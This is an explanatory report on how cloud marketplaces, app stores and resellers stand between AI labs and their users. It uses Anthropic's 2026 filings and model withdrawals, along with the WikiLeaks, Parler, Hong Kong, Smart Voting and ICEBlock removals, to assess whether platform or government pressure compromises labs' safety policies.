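# Cloud and app-store gatekeepers and the independence of AI labs' safety policies

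## How AI models reach their users and who can cut them off

AI labs are companies that train large AI models and sell access to them. Two of the best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Most users send requests over the internet to a data centre that runs the model, rather than running a copy themselves. Many of these data centres belong to hyperscalers, the few companies that run cloud computing at the largest scale, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. On a phone, users usually send requests through an app downloaded from Apple's or Google's store. In this report, a platform is a cloud provider or app store that stands between a lab and its users.

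Each lab also has a safety policy, which covers what people may use its models for, what safeguards the models carry and when the lab releases them. The usage policy is the part that lists the uses customers must avoid. Platforms have their own rules and interests, and their other customers include governments that spend heavily on cloud computing. A government that finds a lab's policy too strict or too lax can therefore press the platform instead of the lab. How effective this pressure is depends a good deal on contracts and engineering.

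### Five routes to a model

Suppose an office worker wants Claude to summarise a contract. The request can reach the model in five ways.

| Route | Who holds the contract | Whose usage policy binds the customer | Who sees the traffic | Who can switch it off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The lab's own app or website | User and lab | The lab's | The lab | The lab |
| First-party API | Business customer and lab | The lab's | The lab and the business customer | The lab |
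| Model marketplace | Customer and cloud provider; customer and lab | Both companies' | The cloud provider; the lab as far as the terms allow | Either company |
| Phone app from a store | User and lab; lab and store | The lab's (the store's rules bind the lab) | The lab | The lab for the service; the store for downloads and updates |
| Reseller to government | Agency and reseller; reseller and lab or cloud provider | The lab's, if the contracts carry it over | The agency and whoever hosts the model | The host and the reseller; the lab only in some set-ups |

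A worker who uses Claude on Anthropic's own website opens an account and accepts Anthropic's terms. Anthropic can close the account, and it can base that decision on the worker's prompts and Claude's answers, which it keeps for safety purposes on its consumer plans. Anthropic rents machines from a hyperscaler, but the hyperscaler has no contract with the worker over Claude.

A first-party API is a lab's own service that lets other companies' software use its models. A worker might use a legal-research program without knowing that Claude writes its summaries. The contract is between the program's maker and the lab. If the lab closes the maker's account, every user of the program loses the model at once, including those who broke no rules.

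Many large companies prefer a model marketplace, a cloud service through which customers use many labs' models under the cloud provider's account and billing. One example is Amazon Bedrock, operated by Amazon Web Services (AWS). A bank that already keeps its data with AWS can add Claude to the same bill. The bank has accepted AWS's general customer agreement, and under a clause reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, anyone who uses an outside model on Bedrock also agrees to that model's terms. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, Anthropic offers the service, while AWS hosts and manages the environment in which it runs.

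Anthropic's usage policy still applies when customers use its model through Amazon Bedrock, but it is harder for Anthropic to see what they do with it. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's terms for Bedrock, AWS sent the lab usage data, such as the volume of a customer's requests and notices of harmful content, but not the prompts or answers. A lab in that position can forbid a use but depends on the platform to find out about violations.

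In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring that prompts and answers for its strongest models be kept for at least 30 days. The rule applies to two models it released on 9 June: Claude Mythos 5, available to approved partners, and Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with extra safeguards, available to customers in general. It covers Anthropic's own services and the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. According to AWS's *Data retention*, requests to these models on Amazon's Bedrock service fail with an error if the account has retention turned off. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, for most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only the traffic that an automated classifier has flagged, and eligible customers can ask it to keep nothing.

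AWS and Anthropic have made conflicting statements about who holds the stored text. AWS warned customers in its launch announcement, quoted by the security analysts at Securosis, that their data "will leave AWS's data and security boundary". Anthropic says on a help page that the retained data stays inside AWS. Both statements can be true only if the arrangement changed after the launch. A lab that cannot read the stored text must rely on Amazon to detect misuse instead of looking for it itself.

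Either AWS or Anthropic can cut off access to Claude models on Bedrock. AWS can suspend a customer's account or stop offering a model. Anthropic can ask AWS to withdraw one, as it did three days after the June launch. InfoQ (2026) reported that on 12 June AWS told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke all users' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic attributed the request to a US government export control directive. Older Claude models stayed available. AWS's documentation has since covered both Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1.

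A phone app adds Apple or Google as a gatekeeper, though neither reads the conversation. The worker's request travels from the phone to the lab's servers much as it would from a browser. Apple and Google control whether people can find, install and update the app, and their developer agreements require the lab to follow their content rules. If they remove the app, it generally keeps working on phones that already have it, at least until it needs an update, and the lab's website stays available. Removal therefore does the most damage where users have no other easy way to reach the model.

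Government agencies often buy AI models through a reseller, a company that already holds a contract with the agency and supplies the model under it, sometimes as part of a larger software product. The lab may have no contract with the agency, in which case its usage policy applies to the agency's staff only if every contract in the chain includes it. A government buyer with enough bargaining power can also demand an any-lawful-use term, which lets it use the model for any lawful purpose, even one the lab's policy forbids. If the model runs on a classified network, the lab may be unable to see how it is used or cut off access.

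### The four roles of a hyperscaler

The company that lists a lab's models may also rent computers to the lab, own part of it and compete with it. Anthropic disclosed such ties in unusual detail in the prospectus it had to publish to go public in November 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*, examined the October filing and found that Amazon, Google and Microsoft each had all four roles.

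The hyperscalers bring AI labs customers and take a cut of the sales. Cloud marketplaces supplied 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $7.8 billion of $16.3 billion, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). In 2025 Anthropic paid Amazon and Google about $351 million, or some 16 cents on each dollar of sales through their clouds. 龙 reported these figures in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, from a confidential draft of the prospectus that Reuters obtained in September. Amazon and Google also collect payments from customers, and 60% of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic at the end of 2025 was to come through them.

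Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about who the seller is on this route. Anthropic signs contracts directly with cloud customers and books the full price as revenue, arguing that it sets the price and delivers the service. According to the same account, OpenAI has told investors and staff that this inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars.

Losing a supplier does more harm than losing a distributor, because a lab without computing power cannot serve anyone, including the people on its own website, while a lab without a distributor loses only the sales that came through it. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, calculated that Anthropic has committed at least $276.2 billion to the three companies. It owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity. Its own customers have made few such commitments. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's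 on the hook for billions in compute*, pointed out that many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. A threat to sales is more serious for a lab in this position because its revenue can fall quickly while it still owes these payments.

The hyperscalers depend much less on Anthropic's business. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) put the yearly value of each computing contract at 1.5% of the supplier's total revenue for Amazon, 2.1% for Microsoft and 4.1% for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

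By the end of June 2026, Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic: $8 billion in convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, and $10 billion in non-voting preferred stock. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon valued its holding at roughly $74 billion in April. By the end of September, Amazon carried the holding on its books at $238.7 billion. Google obtained an option to buy up to $10 billion of shares at the offering price, and Microsoft agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion.

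This money does not give the investors a vote on safety policy. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the lab's business partners are the main holders of its Class N shares, which carry no vote except where the law requires one. The co-founders jointly control a single share with 50.1% of the ordinary voting power, and a trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects a majority of the board. Amazon's ownership is capped at 12% and Google's at 14.99%.

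Investors are easier to replace than computing power or customers, but they can still influence a lab in a subtler way, by attaching conditions to future funding. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, which Anthropic blacked out in the public copy. A safety rule that drove away customers could in principle cause Anthropic to miss such a target. This influence looks weak for now because Anthropic has plenty of cash. It held $131.7 billion at the end of June (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). On 18 November it priced its offering at $83 a share, which made the 956 million shares it was selling itself worth about $79 billion before costs (Anthropic, 2026).

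Finally, all three companies are also rivals that sell their own AI models, the best known being Google's Gemini. Anthropic warned in the draft prospectus that cloud providers can see its prices and commercial terms, and that this knowledge could affect how they allocate computing power and how hard they promote Claude. It added that relying on a few partners could create conflicts of interest and hurt its access to computing power. In the same draft, 龙 reported, Anthropic also describes the partnerships as a strength, because the clouds' sales forces reach more customers than any single company easily could alone. Both descriptions are plausible, since a company that makes nearly half its sales through one channel benefits from that channel and would be hurt by losing it.

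The roles give a hyperscaler conflicting incentives. If Amazon dropped Claude to help its own models, it would damage its stake in Anthropic, which is worth more than twice what Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon, so a threat to do this would be hard to believe. A threat that started with a government would be easier to believe, because Amazon would then have to weigh its stake against its public contracts and legal exposure, and Anthropic could not be sure what Amazon would decide.

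### When a safety policy counts as independent

A platform can hold power over a lab for years without using it, so a list of dependencies does not settle whether the lab sets its own rules. A better test is whether the lab would have made the same decision to keep or change a rule if neither the platform nor one of its clients had threatened it with a loss. If so, its policy was independent in that instance.

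"Its own reasons" can include profit. If a lab drops a restriction because customers find it annoying and it expects to sell more without it, that is the lab's own commercial choice, though perhaps a bad one. But if it drops the restriction because a cloud provider would otherwise delist the model, it is not acting for its own reasons. Cases between these two are harder to judge, as when a platform passes on a client's complaint without threatening any consequence. The lab may have learned something about its customers, or it may have good reason to suspect that the platform will penalize it for ignoring the message.

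Independence is also different from safety. A platform can push a careless lab to adopt safeguards it should already have had, which makes the lab's policy safer but less independent.

If a lab changes a safety rule after a threat to cut it off, the change does not by itself prove pressure, because nobody can observe what the lab would have done without the threat. Labs also revise their policies when a new model can do more harm, when they find a new kind of misuse, when a law changes or in response to competitors. A change is evidence of pressure only to the extent that the threat made it more likely.

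Anthropic, not Amazon, imposed the 30-day data retention rule on Bedrock, though the new setting alone could have suggested that Amazon wanted the data. Anthropic explained the rule by its models' increased capabilities, some of which could be used maliciously. The rule also made the marketplace less attractive, and Securosis complained that it had ended Bedrock's neutrality as a broker between customers and labs. Anthropic may have lost business too. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, listed the retention issue among several possible reasons for slower growth in the third quarter in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Revenue still rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.0 billion in the third (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), so any lost business cannot have been crippling. Still, a platform is unlikely to impose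 a rule that makes its own marketplace less attractive and loses the lab some customers.

An unchanged rule doesn't prove that there was no pressure, either. The lab may have refused to give in to heavy pressure, in which case its policy held but the lab suffered for it. It may have foreseen the platform's objection and never written the stricter rule the lab wanted, which leaves no trace in the published text. A lab can also leave its public usage policy unchanged but enforce a rule less strictly, or grant one large customer an exception in a private contract.

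Better evidence comes from the order of events and from documents. If a lab drafted a change before it was threatened, the threat did not cause the change. If competing labs that faced no threat made the same change in the same months, a common cause is more likely. Contracts, court filings and internal messages can show what a company feared at the time, though they usually become public only after a lawsuit, a leak or a share offering. A lab that gives up revenue to keep a rule shows that it cares about the rule, but if it drops the rule and keeps the revenue, it could have been responding to the threat or have changed its mind.

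### Five questions to ask of each case

The test requires answers to five questions: who applied the pressure, how and on what legal basis they did so, how the platform responded, and where else the target could go.

A platform that cuts off a company is often acting at someone else's request. A government, a group of activists or a rival may have gone to the platform because the company itself would not yield. Pressuring a company's business partners to stop dealing with it is called a secondary boycott, and it works best on partners who have little to lose by complying. A distributor can delist a product, a supplier can withhold machines, an investor can hold back money, and an app store can block downloads.

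The legal basis may be a statute, a formal order or a clause in the platform's own terms, or there may be none. Jawboning is informal government pressure on a private company to do something the government has not ordered by law. The difference matters because a target can challenge a formal order in court. Anthropic did so in 2026 after the Pentagon declared it a supply chain risk, a finding that excludes a supplier from certain government systems on security grounds. On 27 August a federal court ruled the designation unlawful retaliation, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. A phone call from an official gives the target much less to challenge, and the target may never learn of it.

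Platforms do not always comply with demands to act against a service. They can cut it off, impose a condition on it, or protect it by refusing the demand or challenging it in court. The effect on the service depends on whether it can move to another cloud, replace its app with a website, or run on its own machines. It also depends on how long the switch takes, since an alternative that needs six months to set up is little help to a service cut off overnight.

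The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from Bedrock shows that the pressure to cut off a model can come from someone other than the company that removes it. The US government applied the pressure, using what Anthropic described as an export control directive. Amazon applied none, and AWS withdrew the models at Anthropic's request. Customers could fall back on older Claude models or switch to another lab, but a second cloud provider was unlikely to help much with access to the two models, because the directive bound Anthropic, which supplies them to every cloud.

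## Amazon's removal of WikiLeaks and Parler

When Amazon's cloud business, AWS, withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic publicly named the government directive behind its request. Responsibility is less clear in two older cases, in which AWS took a whole website offline. In December 2010, it stopped hosting WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, a day after a US Senate committee asked about the site. In January 2021, it suspended Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, four days after a pro-Trump crowd stormed the US Capitol. Neither site involved AI, but Amazon relied on the kind of contract that its ordinary cloud customers still accept.

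### WikiLeaks, December 2010

On 28 November 2010 WikiLeaks and five news organisations began publishing a selection from about 250,000 cables that US embassies had sent to the State Department. Unknown attackers were already flooding the site with traffic to knock it offline. *WikiLeaks fights to stay online amid attacks* (Satter and Svensson, 2010) reported that WikiLeaks responded by moving to Amazon's servers, which could absorb the traffic. *Amazon's Wikileaks Takedown* (2010), a blog post from Harvard, pointed out that only a few core services can withstand attacks of this size, and that a site that shelters with one of them comes under its control.

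On Tuesday 30 November, staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee read in the press that Amazon was hosting WikiLeaks and asked the company for an explanation. On Wednesday morning Amazon told them it had stopped hosting the site. The committee's chairman, Joe Lieberman, announced this the same day in *AMAZON SEVERS TIES WITH WIKILEAKS*. He said the decision "should set the standard for other companies" and called on anyone else hosting WikiLeaks to drop it immediately.

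In a statement quoted in CRN's *Amazon*, Amazon denied reports that a government inquiry had prompted it to remove WikiLeaks, and said it had successfully defended against the network attacks. It said it removed WikiLeaks for breaking its terms of service, which required customers to control the rights to whatever they stored and to store nothing that would injure anyone. According to *WikiLeaks accuses 'cowardly' Amazon of lying* (2010), Amazon said it was clear that WikiLeaks did not own the classified material.

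These reasons are not very convincing. Amazon said that WikiLeaks might be endangering innocent people by publishing unredacted documents, but the site had then published only hundreds of cables, in redacted form. The ownership rule, read literally, would also stop a newspaper from storing a leaked memo on Amazon's servers.

Observers disagreed about how much the committee mattered. *State Power and the Response to Wikileaks* (2010), a post on the political science blog Crooked Timber, expressed "no doubt" that US political pressure caused the removal. Reitman and Hofmann, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thought it was impossible to know. Amazon did have a motive to please Washington. The journalist Josh Marshall, quoted in The American Conservative's *Sen. Zhou Lieberman (Ind., PRC)*, was surprised that Amazon had accepted WikiLeaks as a customer at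 all when it had so much at stake with the federal government.

The timing also suggests that the committee's questions led to the removal, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because Amazon had hosted WikiLeaks for only a few days and had had little time to notice a breach by itself. The inquiry most likely prompted Amazon to look at the site, and nobody outside the company can say whether it then acted out of fear or because it judged that WikiLeaks had broken its contract.

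Other companies followed within days. Benkler (2011), in *WikiLeaks and the PROTECT-IP Act*, listed the services that WikiLeaks lost and what it found to replace them:

| Date (2010) | Company | Service withdrawn | Replacement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 December | Amazon | Storage | OVH, a French hosting company |
| 2 December | EveryDNS | Directing visitors from wikileaks.org to the site | A Swiss address, wikileaks.ch, and copies run by volunteers |
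| 4 December | PayPal | Donations | None that worked |
| By 5 December | OVH | Storage | Servers of Sweden's Pirate Party, then a Swedish storage company |
| 6–7 December | MasterCard, Visa | Card payments | Substitutes, but only gradually |
| 17 December | Bank of America | Payments | As for the cards |
| 20 December | Apple | Another developer's iPhone app for searching the cables | None on the iPhone; Android apps and the web remained |

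EveryDNS said it dropped WikiLeaks because attacks on the site threatened the rest of its network. A PayPal vice president attributed the company's decision to a State Department letter of 27 November, although the letter said only that someone had broken the law and did not accuse WikiLeaks. OVH's manager, Octave Klaba, at first resisted a French minister's call to remove the site, saying the courts should decide, and asked a judge to rule, but OVH had dropped the content by 5 December.

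No legal order compelled any of these companies to act. Benkler, a Harvard law professor, argued that no US court would have granted one, because the First Amendment protected the publication. He found the Obama administration's denials of private threats plausible and did not think his argument depended on whether there had been any. In his account, politicians publicly implied that WikiLeaks was criminal, and companies worried about their image then did what the Constitution barred the government from doing. The law also limits how far officials may press private companies, but the inquiry to Amazon would have been a poor test case because Amazon said it had no effect.

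The WikiLeaks site survived because hosting companies were easy to replace. Thousands of volunteers put up copies, and the Swiss company that managed the new address refused to withdraw it. Payment firms were harder to replace because a handful of them handled nearly all payments. WikiLeaks apparently lost 80 to 90% of its revenue in the first two months.

### Parler, January 2021

Parler had been an AWS customer since June 2018 and had grown to 15 million accounts by its own count. It preferred to remove as little content as possible and advertised its light moderation. According to Axios' *Amazon says violent posts prompted Parler shutdown* (2021), Amazon told a court that it had first written to Parler on 17 November 2020, giving two examples of violent posts and asking how the company dealt with them. Over the next seven weeks, Amazon flagged more than 100 pieces of content, including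 threats against members of Congress.

The Capitol riot was on Wednesday 6 January. On Friday, Apple gave Parler 24 hours to submit a plan for better moderation. Google removed the app from its store the same day without setting a deadline. According to *Google suspends Parler from app store after deadly Capitol violence* (Axios, 2021), Google said it had reminded Parler of its policy in recent months. *Apple boots conservative social site Parler from App Store* (Gurman, 2021) reported that Apple removed the app on Saturday. AWS told Parler the same day that it would suspend its account at 11:59 p.m. on Sunday, and Parler went offline Sunday night.

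The companies cited similar violations. In a letter to Congress, Apple (2021) listed posts that encouraged violence, glorified Nazism or called for attacks on specific people, and said Parler lacked the moderation that Apple's guidelines require of apps with user posts. In its notice, reproduced in *Response to Congress Letter re Parler Suspension* (Amazon Web Services, 2021), AWS cited 98 posts that encouraged violence, many of them still online. Parler had proposed using volunteers to remove such posts, but AWS did not believe they could keep up. Parler later acknowledged a backlog of about 26,000 posts that potentially encouraged violence.

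AWS also faced pressure from its own staff. BuzzFeed News reported that employees had publicly called for a ban and filed internal complaints, while thousands of people signed a petition. According to Fox News' *Parler sues Amazon after being forced to shut down following ban*, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had publicly urged Apple and Google to act, though not Amazon. AWS told Congress that it had consulted nobody outside the company and had followed its ordinary abuse process.

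Such decisions are not routine, however. A Bloomberg report carried by TechCentral quoted a person familiar with earlier cases as saying that AWS's chief executive was always involved. In 2020, AWS, which has millions of customers, acted against content on about 75 accounts, excluding cases of spam, malware and phishing.

Amazon's warnings to Parler began seven weeks before the riot, which is good evidence that it had its own objections to the site. But it kept hosting Parler until after the riot, when the app stores had also acted against it. Amazon's objections were probably necessary for the suspension but not sufficient. Two Republican lawmakers said in *Sen. Lee, Rep. Buck Question Big Tech CEOs on Actions Against Parler* (Office of Senator Mike Lee, 2021) that the timing gave "the appearance of close coordination". Apple and Amazon both denied coordinating. Three companies reacting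 to the same riot could easily have reached the same decision in the same weekend, and no evidence of an agreement came out in court.

### What the contract allowed

Parler sued on 11 January and asked a federal court in Seattle for a preliminary injunction, which would have restored its service until a trial. Judge Barbara Rothstein refused ten days later. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021) was based largely on two clauses in the AWS contract. The first let either side end the contract if the other committed a serious breach and failed to fix it within 30 days, and Parler said it had not been given those 30 days. But the second let AWS end the contract "immediately upon notice" whenever it had the right to suspend the customer, which another section allowed if the customer was in breach. Parler did not deny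 that some posts broke the rules, so it was unlikely to win on this point.

Parler's other main claim was that Amazon had conspired to help Twitter, which Parler said carried similar posts without being punished. Rothstein found no evidence of a conspiracy. AWS did not host Twitter's main service, so it could not have suspended that service. Parler did not claim a violation of free speech rights, which apply only against the government.

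The ruling did not settle whether Amazon had broken the contract. Parler dropped the federal case on 2 March and sued again in a Washington state court for defamation and breach of contract, according to The Hill's *Parler drops federal lawsuit against Amazon, files in state court*. Amazon moved that case to federal court, but Rothstein sent it back to state court (US District Court for the Western District of Washington, *Order Granting Motion for Remand*, 2021).

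The standard contract that AWS published in June 2026 is slightly more favorable to customers. AWS can still suspend a customer immediately for a material breach, which would take a website offline, but it can end the contract on that ground only if the problem cannot be fixed or remains 30 days after the suspension. AWS can also end the contract for any reason with 30 days' notice, or at once "to comply with the law or requests of governmental entities". "Requests" covers demands that no law backs, so if a committee's staff asked AWS today to drop a site, AWS could arguably cite the request without having to find a breach.

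Suing for money would not help much either. Under the same contract, AWS accepts no liability for making its services unavailable, and it caps most other damages at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Rothstein ruled against Parler partly because money could compensate for much of its loss. A customer on the current terms could therefore be refused an order restoring its service because damages are available, yet be entitled to hardly any under the contract.

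Parler's chief executive, John Matze, had predicted an outage of up to a week. On the day of the ruling, the site still had only a bare-bones page on a Russian-owned service (Rosenblatt, 2021, *Parler loses early legal battle to get its Trump-friendly social network back*). It returned on 15 February, after five weeks, hosted by SkySilk, a Los Angeles company (Turton, 2021, *Parler Is Back Online, Running On Cloud Hosting Provider SkySilk*). At least six larger providers had reportedly turned it down first (PYMNTS, *Parler Drops Antitrust Suit Against Amazon*). AWS had preserved Parler's data and offered to help with the move, so the delay came mostly from the difficulty of finding a willing host.

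### Whether a hosting company should decide

Amazon's defenders argue first that it is free to choose its customers. CSIS's *WikiLeaks and Free Flow of Information on the Internet*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, noted that Amazon had explained its reasons and that people who dislike a company's terms can, "at least theoretically", take their business elsewhere. A second argument is that the content itself is dangerous. Rothstein accepted that forcing AWS to host Parler's violent posts would interfere with the company's efforts to keep its services from promoting violence, and held that the public interest did not favour forcing it to host them.

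This second argument is much stronger for Parler than for WikiLeaks. Days after a deadly riot, Parler admitted to having thousands of dangerous posts on its platform, while the harm from the cables was mostly a prediction. Officials had made similar predictions about WikiLeaks' earlier releases of military records, and Benkler noted that the Pentagon's own assessments later suggested the harm had not occurred.

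Critics object that companies that run internet infrastructure should not decide who may speak. The same Crooked Timber post argued that a state does not have to control every website if it can influence the few companies they all need. Human Rights First (2010) wrote to Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, to ask how the company had decided to drop WikiLeaks and to warn that its US policies would have consequences worldwide. A decade later, Lee and Buck complained that nobody had accused Parler of breaking any law and that it had not received the fair procedure companies normally expect in a contract dispute.

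Their complaint about procedure is valid even if Amazon was right about Parler. AWS writes the rules, judges whether a customer has broken them and suspends the customer, who can appeal only to AWS employees. This process may still produce sensible decisions, but the customer has no way to find out whether a politician's call affected the result.

### From a small website to a large lab

Parler paid AWS more than $300,000 a month, or roughly $3.6 million a year, a negligible amount for Amazon. Amazon has far more to lose with Anthropic, as both its supplier and a major shareholder, and would not drop Anthropic over a few weeks of employee complaints. A lab of this size can also negotiate its own contract, so AWS's standard terms are a poor guide to how quickly Amazon could cut it off, though they are a better guide for a small AI company that rents its servers with a credit card.

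But a large AI lab would find it harder to change hosts than WikiLeaks or Parler did. WikiLeaks could survive on volunteers' servers because anyone could copy the cables, and Parler needed only one mid-sized host. A large lab needs enormous numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can supply. It also can't let volunteers host its models, because anyone with a copy could remove the safeguards.

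The payment companies may be a closer parallel than the hosts. Anthropic relies on cloud marketplaces for much of its income. Amazon Web Services' *Service Terms for AWS Marketplace Sellers*, which cover Amazon's general software marketplace, let AWS end existing subscribers' use of a product as soon as AWS disables the seller. A lab that lost a marketplace could keep its website and models running but still lose a large share of its income, much as WikiLeaks stayed online while its donations collapsed.

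A platform with a large stake in a lab is more likely to demand changes than to remove it. Apple demanded changes from Parler after removing its app. Apple's reviewers negotiated with the company for three months, and in April 2021 they approved a new version with stricter moderation. Parler had also rewritten its community guidelines by the time its website returned, according to WHYY's *After weeks of being offline, Parler finds a new web host*. The new rules were probably safer, but Parler had shown little interest in adopting them before it lost its host and its place in the app stores.

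## Apps removed at governments' demand, from Hong Kong to TikTok

By Apple's account, it removed Parler for breaking its content rules, and no US official had ordered it to. Governments have been more directly involved in other removals. They have threatened a store's business or its employees, demanded removal without any legal order, and passed a law that fines stores for carrying an app. Stores are a convenient target because a government has to persuade only one or two companies. In most countries, iPhone users can install apps only from Apple's store. Apple and Google also run a separate storefront for each country, so they can remove an app in one country and still offer it everywhere else.

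### Protest apps in Hong Kong and Russia

During the 2019 pro-democracy protests, people in Hong Kong used a map called HKmap.live to see where police and protesters were. Apple at first rejected the iPhone app, saying it "facilitates, enables, and encourages an activity that is not legal", according to Pixel Envy's *Tim Cook's Internal Email Regarding the Removal of HKmap.live App*. Apple approved the app after an internal review, as MacRumors' *Tim Cook Defends Removal of Hong Kong Mapping App From App Store* (2019) reported, and it soon topped the travel section of Apple's Hong Kong store. On 8 October the *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, accused Apple of "protecting rioters" and warned that this recklessness would cause the company "much trouble", according to Fortune (2019). Apple removed the app within two days.

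Apple said that people had used the app to endanger police and residents (SiliconANGLE, 2019, *Apple CEO Tim Cook lambasted for pulling Hong Kong protest app*). Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, defended removing the app in an email to staff that Reuters verified (Barrett, 2019, *Apple CEO Tim Cook Defends Decision to Drop Hong Kong Protest Map*). Cook wrote that the map's information was benign in itself, but that the Hong Kong police's cybercrime unit and some users had given Apple credible information that people were using it to attack individual officers and to commit crimes where no police were present.

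This explanation is possible, since a live map of police positions can be misused, but the timing counts against it. Only days earlier, Apple had considered whether the app was legal and decided to allow it. Much of the new information came from the police force that the app tracked, and Apple did not publish the evidence. The newspaper named no penalty, but it did not need to, because Apple had a lot to lose in China, which provided about a sixth of its sales that year and assembled most of its iPhones. The removal made the map harder to find, but protesters could still open it in a web browser.

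Russia's government made more specific threats two years later. Allies of the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny had built an app for Smart Voting, a project that told voters in each district which candidate had the best chance of beating the ruling party's. On 19 August 2021 the Russian internet regulator, Roskomnadzor, ordered Apple and Google to disable the app in Russia because of its links to Navalny's outlawed foundation, according to Meduza (2021). Both companies left it up for four weeks. On 16 September a Roskomnadzor official said the companies could be fined, and their representatives told a commission of the upper house of parliament that they could not say what the companies would do, according to Interfax's *Smart Voting app removed from Google Play and App Store* (2021). Apple and Google removed the app the next morning, as three days of voting began.

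People familiar with the decisions said that the authorities had threatened to arrest employees. A person close to Google told Bloomberg that officials had threatened to imprison its local staff (Meyer, 2021), and the New York Times reported that the officials had named specific people. In an AFP report carried by RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, another source described "bullying tactics and threats of arrest" against Apple's employees. These sources were all anonymous, but they spoke to several news organisations and their accounts agree. The threats also explain why the companies gave in when they did, after ignoring a formal order for a month. The threat of fines came at about the same time and may have contributed, though a fine is a much smaller worry for Google than the imprisonment of its staff.

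The Kremlin welcomed the removal as "compliance with legal requirements". This was accurate in that Roskomnadzor had issued an order, which China's government had not publicly done over HKmap.live. But the removal was still political, because the order came from a government that has banned its main opponent's organisation.

The pressure on Apple and Google also affected Telegram, a messaging service whose app they distribute. Telegram had hosted a Smart Voting bot, an automated account that gave out the same recommendations, and the bot disappeared during the election. Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, attributed this to the two companies' example and complained that they "dictate the rules of the game", according to The Moscow Times (2021). Similarly, an AI lab with no office or staff in a country could still have to change what its chatbot answers there, because Apple and Google do have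 staff there and their stores carry its app.

### ICEBlock and the attorney general

US officials cannot lawfully threaten to jail Apple's employees for distributing an app that the Constitution protects. They can ask Apple to remove it, but it is hard to say when a request becomes a threat.

ICEBlock was an iPhone app that let people report sightings of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers to nearby users. Apple had carried it since April 2025. On 2 October, Attorney General Pamela Bondi announced that the Justice Department had "reached out to Apple today demanding they remove the ICEBlock app" and that Apple had done so. She cited no court order or law requiring Apple to act. EFF's *Amended Complaint* (2026), later filed by the app's developer, Joshua Aaron, opens with her announcement.

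Apple said it had acted on information from law enforcement about safety risks, and there was reason for concern. Eight days earlier, a gunman had fired on an ICE office in Dallas and killed two detainees, and officials said he had looked for apps that tracked ICE officers. Apple told Aaron that ICEBlock gave out locations that people could use to harm officers, and that this broke its rule against "defamatory, discriminatory, or mean-spirited" content, though that rule does not fit a map app well.

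That month Apple also removed Eyes Up, an archive of videos of ICE operations, under the same rule, which fits it even less well. Its creator, Mark Hodges, says that the app gives no live locations and that videos are vetted before publication, according to The Indianapolis Focal's *Trump administration backs off effort to censor Indiana man's ICE monitoring app* (2026). If so, the safety argument for removing ICEBlock hardly applies to Eyes Up, which suggests that Apple was removing a category of apps that officials disliked rather than judging the danger of each.

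Apple rejected Hodges' appeal, but Eyes Up kept its website and stayed in Google's store. ICEBlock existed only for the iPhone, so new users could no longer get it.

### What a plaintiff must prove

The First Amendment restricts only the government, so a developer has to sue the officials rather than Apple, and show that the officials used Apple to do what they could not legally do themselves. The Supreme Court has explained how to show this in three main cases.

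*Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) concerned a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban books, but it thanked distributors in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend obscenity prosecutions. A police officer then visited to ask what they had done. One distributor stopped selling the listed books, and four publishers sued. The Supreme Court ruled this unconstitutional censorship, even though no one had seized a book or charged a distributor. It did not accept that the distributor had complied voluntarily, because people do not lightly ignore officials' veiled threats of prosecution. The Court also held that the publishers could sue, although the commission had written only to distributors.

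In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the NRA, a gun rights group, alleged that Maria Vullo, while she was New York's chief financial regulator, told the insurer Lloyd's that her department would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. A plaintiff must show conduct that a reasonable person would take, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Courts consider the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company understood the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. An offer of leniency can count as a threat. Officials may still criticise speech and try to persuade a company to drop it. *Vullo* also came up in Anthropic's case against the Pentagon.

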